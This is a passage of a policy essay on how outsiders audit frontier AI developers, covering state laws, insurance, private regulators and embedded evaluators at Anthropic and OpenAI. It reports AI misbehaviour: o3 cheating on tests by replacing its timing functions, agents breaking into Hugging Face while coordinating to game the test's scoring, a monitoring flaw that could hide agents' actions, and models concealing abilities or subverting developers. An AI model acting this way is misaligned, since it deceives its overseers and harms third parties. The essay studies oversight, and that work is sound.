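Federal law could pre-empt, or override, the state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois and California passed more AI laws in 2026.

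The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed private verifiers, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The verifiers would audit how developers manage risk and report to federal overseers, who could then learn information that a developer had withheld from the public.

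Illinois has prepared for a federal law by allowing developers to follow federal rules instead of the state's if the state finds the federal rules at least roughly as strict on incident reports and independent audits. The White House Accord is very unlikely to qualify because it is not binding. The Illinois law also pre-empts city regulation of frontier models.

A single federal law would spare developers the cost of meeting several slightly different sets of rules. But if one federal office supervised every AI audit, outsiders would have no other supervisor's judgements to compare with its own, and that kind of comparison is what exposed lenient bank examiners.

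### Investigations, lawsuits and whistleblowers

Once government lawyers suspect a company of breaking the law, they can demand more from it than an auditor can. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce its demands. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The public may learn little from the investigation, because the FTC generally has to keep what it collects confidential unless it brings a case. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss commissioners who pursue an investigation he dislikes.

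State lawyers don't answer to the president. In a civil lawsuit, such as the one California brought against OpenAI in November 2026, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial. The state may be able to obtain internal messages that a company would not show an auditor. But the demands must relate to the claims in the suit, a judge can keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement may end the case before the public sees any evidence.

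MultiState reports that only the state attorney general can enforce the frontier AI laws in Illinois, California and New York. An injured person may still sue under ordinary law, but a public-interest group can't sue a developer for skipping its audit. If an attorney general who is friendly to the industry chooses not to enforce the law, nobody else can. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism would give public-interest groups the same right to sue as the regulator.

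The Illinois act also requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition leaves out many near misses. The theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but from 2029 the state will produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about them.

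Employees may know about problems that never become reportable incidents. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). In Illinois, a large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for safety staff. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with its directors every quarter, except any director the report accuses. With these protections, employees could tell an outsider where to look, but they can report only the dangers they recognise.

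### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion even though one auditor checked the evidence and the other took the company's word for it. To make the difference clear, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust. The last column applies each level to the developer that promised ten tests.

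| Level | Access and scope | Status | What the auditor could rule out in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly particular systems, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice | Obvious dangers in the model that the company supplied, if customers really use that model |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Missing tests, if the records are genuine |
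| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible | Many errors and gaps across the company, but not every deliberate deception |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the evidence without trusting the company | Not yet feasible | Any significant deception, including forged test records |

Illinois does not set a level. Its auditors must assess a developer's internal controls, which requires a broad look at the company, as AAL-2 does. But the access clause is vague enough that a cautious auditor might accept much less information than a determined one.

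Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions change. A developer can alter a model the week after an audit, so a yearly certificate may describe a system that no longer exists. They propose periodic reviews, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

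They recognise the danger of letting companies shop for auditors. They suggest standard contract terms, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspections seem to improve audits even when clients pay for them. An equivalent body for AI audits would need access to the auditors' working papers. Without them, it could judge only how well the reports were written.

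### Licensed private regulators

The Institute for Law and AI describes the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which AI developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would license these regulators and hold them to its safety standards, but they would compete to find the best way of meeting those standards.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers that met a private body's standards would gain protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that turned his approach into model legislation and sponsored California's SB 813.

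Supporters of both versions argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and write rules that soon become outdated. Ball cites laws that identify dangerous models by setting a threshold for the computing power used to train them. Some of these thresholds missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. He would therefore regulate companies instead of models. Illinois has partly met this objection by counting later training towards its threshold and basing its heavier duties on a company's revenue.

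Ball adds that a private body could pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. INPO, the nuclear industry's self-inspection body, similarly shares lessons among plants, but its criticism of the Peach Bottom plant had little effect until the government shut the plant down.

Legislatures have so far been cautious about protecting developers from lawsuits. An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded certified companies. The Institute for Law and AI describes that bill as a failure, but the governor signed a version without the shield on September 9, 2026. It allows courts to treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court without making them immune.

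The Institute mainly objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. A strict verifier would then lose business to a lenient one, and the liability shield could make this worse. Suppose a lenient verifier demands safeguards that cost $5 million a year and leave $80 million in expected harm from customers' misuse, while a strict one demands safeguards that cost $30 million and leave $20 million.

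| Verifier | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm to others | Developer's cost with a full shield | Developer's cost if it must pay for all harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | $5m | $80m | $5m | $85m |
| Strict | $30m | $20m | $30m | $50m |

With the shield, the developer saves $25 million by choosing the lenient verifier, and expected harm to the public rises by $60 million. Ball's plan includes safeguards against verifiers competing by lowering their standards. For instance, a state could withdraw a lax verifier's licence and cancel the protection of every company it had certified, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax verifiers.

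But the state would first have to notice that the verifier was lax, which is hard to do from its clients' safety records if disasters are rare. Suppose a strict verifier's client has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and a lenient verifier's client has a 2 percent chance. Their chances of going five years without a disaster are about 98 percent and 90 percent, respectively. To tell the verifiers apart sooner, the state would have to repeat some of their tests itself.

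Supporters can fairly reply that a single public regulator may be worse. It can also be captured, and Ball also thinks it would adapt too slowly. A developer unhappy with a strict private body would have to persuade the government to tolerate a lenient one. These are reasons to try several verifiers, but not to let the developer choose among them.

### Making insurers bear the risk

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that ignores a danger may have to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge risky developers more. In the illustration, if the premium equals the expected harm, the strict safeguards save the developer $35 million a year.

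That result depends on victims being able to win compensation. If they can prove only a quarter of the harm in court, the premium falls to $20 million with lenient safeguards and $5 million with strict ones. Including the cost of the safeguards, the developer pays $25 million for the lenient option and $35 million for the strict one, so it again makes the wrong choice and picks the lenient option. Harms that people can't trace to their source weaken insurance just as they weaken fire-alarm oversight.

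Insurers also have little experience of rare AI disasters to use in setting prices, and a very large loss could exceed what they can pay. Some may prefer not to offer cover at all, and Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. When private companies began to build nuclear plants in the 1950s, American insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 and promised public money above the private cover, which left taxpayers with much of the risk from the largest accidents.

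Insurance might also leave the public uninformed, because an insurer could discover a serious fault, raise the premium and keep the reason confidential. A legislature could address this by letting the insurer choose the auditor and requiring the auditor to publish its findings with narrow redactions. The developer would still bear the cost through its premium, but it could no longer replace an auditor for being too strict.

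## What outside assessors have been able to see at AI companies

Until the Illinois law begins requiring audits in 2028, American AI companies mostly decide which outsiders to let in, and a contract sets out what those outsiders may examine and publish. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company for a period with access to its internal systems. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models.

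### Short tests before release

Assessors used to get a nearly finished model for a few weeks. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's view that it would need to test the final version and train it further to reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities. It also quotes METR describing its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, with no formal commitments on access.

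In 2025 METR had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before release, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. The model cheated in about 1 to 2 percent of test cases. In one, it replaced the functions that timed its program, so that the program seemed to run extremely fast. METR warned that such tests were no longer adequate, partly because a model might hide its abilities during testing and behave differently later. METR could show that o3 cheated with access to the model alone, but it would have needed the training records to find out whether OpenAI's training had rewarded similar tricks.

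In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Besides the usual access to a model, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, which let it examine the company's reasoning.

METR did not always accept that reasoning. Anthropic's next risk report relied partly on a survey of how its employees used AI. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR kept its access after this criticism, and Anthropic gave it deeper access later that year. Auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, expected to lose clients if they reported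 violations.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated and published their findings on August 26. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

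Establishing this required a record of what the agents had written to each other, so sending questions to a finished model would not have been enough. METR called its investigation "brief". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that METR described its methods in an appendix but withheld its prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the published findings about as well as she can.

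METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, in a pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

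OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it redacted. A reader therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed a technical detail or the worst finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

OpenAI had some reason for caution, because publicly describing a weakness in a monitoring system might help someone exploit it. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, according to CNA. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

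### The September pledges and Anthropic's three tiers

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment and promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

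The negotiations that followed were mostly about what evaluators could publish. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic had become more open during the talks, according to a person familiar with them.

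Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. It is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators may examine | What they may publish | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks |
| Second | More information | Their findings, with redactions they can publicly dispute | None announced |
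| Third | Nearly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

In the first tier, Anthropic can veto publication of an assessor's findings. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and if it found the chapter badly wrong, it would need Anthropic's permission to say so publicly. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

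Under the third tier, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on AI safety. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

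METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Few people would object to withholding customer data. Legal privilege could matter more after an incident, because a company often asks its lawyers to investigate, and their conclusions may then be privileged, though the underlying logs generally would not be. Architecture, the basic design of a model, is an obvious trade secret, but it can also affect safety. A design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, for instance, would make the model harder to monitor.

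Six people is also a small team for a company of this size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He also rejects Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners, because large banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. His objection is strong if the aim is to certify the whole company, but a small team can accomplish much more by investigating a single, well-chosen question.

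### METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI greatly accelerates the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before companies or governments have prepared for them. Most of this research happens inside companies, so outsiders have little direct evidence of its speed.

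The assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, which overlaps with the start of the third-tier arrangement. But it was a separate project that Anthropic and METR began earlier in the year, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The terms also differed. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, whereas it later promised to make only narrow redactions.

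METR received data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's forecasts for future models and its internal analyses of how much its progress had sped up, and interviewed the staff responsible, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

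The most direct evidence was an index that combines many test scores. METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out.

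METR found it harder to identify the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to expand its training compute faster. It attributed around 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If the pace has doubled and the estimate is right, then without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

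Employees gave far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered quickly and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if a ten-week project is half coding and half waiting for experiments to run, AI that makes the coding 12 times as fast shortens the project to about 5.4 weeks, which is slightly less than twice as fast overall.

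METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at ordinary work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates were still rising.

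### What Anthropic had told the public

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

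Since 1.97 is less than two, the public statement may well have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but think those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' report, and Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold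 for "dramatic acceleration".

Testing a released model for three weeks could not have revealed any of this. METR could make the comparison only because it had the company's private records, and it could tell the public because it had some right to publish.

### Conclusions without the evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

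McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

Cotra had argued in September for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. In her view, nobody yet understands the risk of losing control of AI well enough to write precise safety claims that an auditor could verify, so evaluators should work more like scientists and produce new evidence. Readers would have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult questions. She sees three benefits:

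- Companies could learn from one another's safety practices. They find it legally and socially difficult to share such details in private.
- Scientists outside the companies could help to set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from rapid progress.
- Outsiders could judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

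These arguments conflict most when the same fact reveals both the danger and how to make faster progress. A chart of what drives Anthropic's research might well help a competitor, so McCandlish's safety argument is plausible, but it also justifies the redactions that best protect the company's business. Without seeing the removed material, outsiders can't tell how much of it was dangerous and how much was merely useful to competitors. If a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, could read the same evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR, the public could check METR's judgement without seeing the secrets.

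The report's headline finding, that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, is also ambiguous as evidence that Anthropic tolerates bad news. The finding might alarm regulators, but it might also attract investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. METR's finding that the August report had understated the acceleration is better evidence, because a company about to sell shares has no obvious reason to want the public to hear that its disclosures were incomplete.

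### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. It offered them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms in detail.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people who use or develop them. It will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to check four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. In the first stage, Apollo will have access to selected released and unreleased models, versions saved at different points in training,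 relevant training data, records of flagged behaviour, and the computing power to run its own tests.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, so it may find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce, another evaluator, will look for gaps in the company's tests of how its models behave after further training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

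Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. It will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea.

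The most unusual terms concern what employees tell Apollo. OpenAI has approved a list of staff for the assessors to speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

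Suppose an engineer on the approved list mentions to Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can check the monitoring records and publish the finding if they show the gap. If the records are unclear, Apollo has to ask OpenAI. A formal answer would be more reliable than a casual remark, which might be mistaken, because a company takes a greater risk when it lies in a formal statement. But if OpenAI declines to answer, the public learns only that Apollo could not confirm something. An engineer who isn't on the list is in a worse position, because Apollo must contact the company before hearing the details.

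Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that talking to staff helps outsiders discover what they are missing. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the work they would do, but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning that pledge.

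OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. These are reasonable features for a first phase with a clear end date, but they don't amount to employee-like access, since an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without telling the company first.

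### Comparing the terms

The table applies the five parts of access to four arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | METR in Anthropic's third tier | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Entry** | Accompanied visits | Of little importance for this question | Office space | A team within the company for four months |
| **Records** | Internal code and documents | Training, computing and forecast data, and the private risk report | Nearly what risk staff see, with three exclusions | Selected training and monitoring records, but no Slack |
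| **Technical systems** | The monitoring system | Scores from unreleased models | Internal systems | Selected models, with computing power for tests |
| **Talks with staff** | Some technical staff | Interviews with relevant staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | Approved staff; others only after OpenAI knows |
| **Publication** | A broad summary, with redactions the assessors could not disclose | Conclusions, with most of the key evidence redacted | No veto; narrow redactions METR can dispute | Two reports, with limits on what staff say |

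The third tier looks strongest in every relevant row, but it is the newest, and the table lists rights that have only been promised alongside rights that evaluators have already used. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how narrow its "narrowly defined" redactions will be.

METR published its own proposals the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to let assessors interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The pilot at OpenAI fell short on redactions. The November report was more open and appeared only a week after the assessment ended. Apollo's agreement meets much of the proposal on openness, because Apollo can list questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may not request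 a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But a list of approved staff is hard to reconcile with private interviews, at least for employees who are not on it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to this standard. It takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It therefore doesn't need fees from AI companies, which removes the main weakness of the auditee-pays model. However, companies give METR free use of their models for its evaluations, research and engineering, and it needs their permission for high-access work. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to return has some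 reason to stay on good terms with them.

### Why the companies let assessors in

Legal requirements don't explain these arrangements well. The Illinois audits are more than a year away, and the EU's voluntary code of practice doesn't require companies to give evaluators an office. Mowshowitz notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit the four assessors. Companies may still have expected that a good voluntary system would shape later laws or make legislators less eager to pass them.

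The Hugging Face attack came too late to explain how the access began. Anthropic had been sharing private documents with METR since 2025, and McCandlish dates the start of the November project to earlier in 2026. The pilot at OpenAI began about a week after the attack, so the three organisations had probably planned it beforehand. But the attack seems to have made access more urgent and more public. Altman promised employee-like access after details of the attack had alarmed people in the field, as NPR reports.

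Competition between the two companies probably mattered too. Altman made his pledge in response to Amodei's, and OpenAI would have looked as though it had something to hide if it had refused to match its rival that week. But it had little competitive reason to match the detailed terms, which few people would read. Anthropic announced employee-like access for six people in October, and a month later OpenAI announced something narrower.

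Political pressure is harder to separate from the rest. OpenAI said its programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro takes this as an admission that politics forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI's statement doesn't go that far. California also sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit itself can't have prompted the four agreements, which differ in scope and must have taken more than a few days to negotiate, but OpenAI may have known that the state was investigating.

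Google, Meta and xAI also signed the Accord. Google DeepMind and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of models. None of these steps commits a company to giving evaluators an office, its training records or the freedom to question its staff.

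Voluntary access can mislead anyone who compares companies. METR's November report covers only Anthropic, and a competitor might be accelerating its research just as quickly without any outsider having measured it. The company that granted access then appears in the headlines, which gives the others a reason to refuse assessors.
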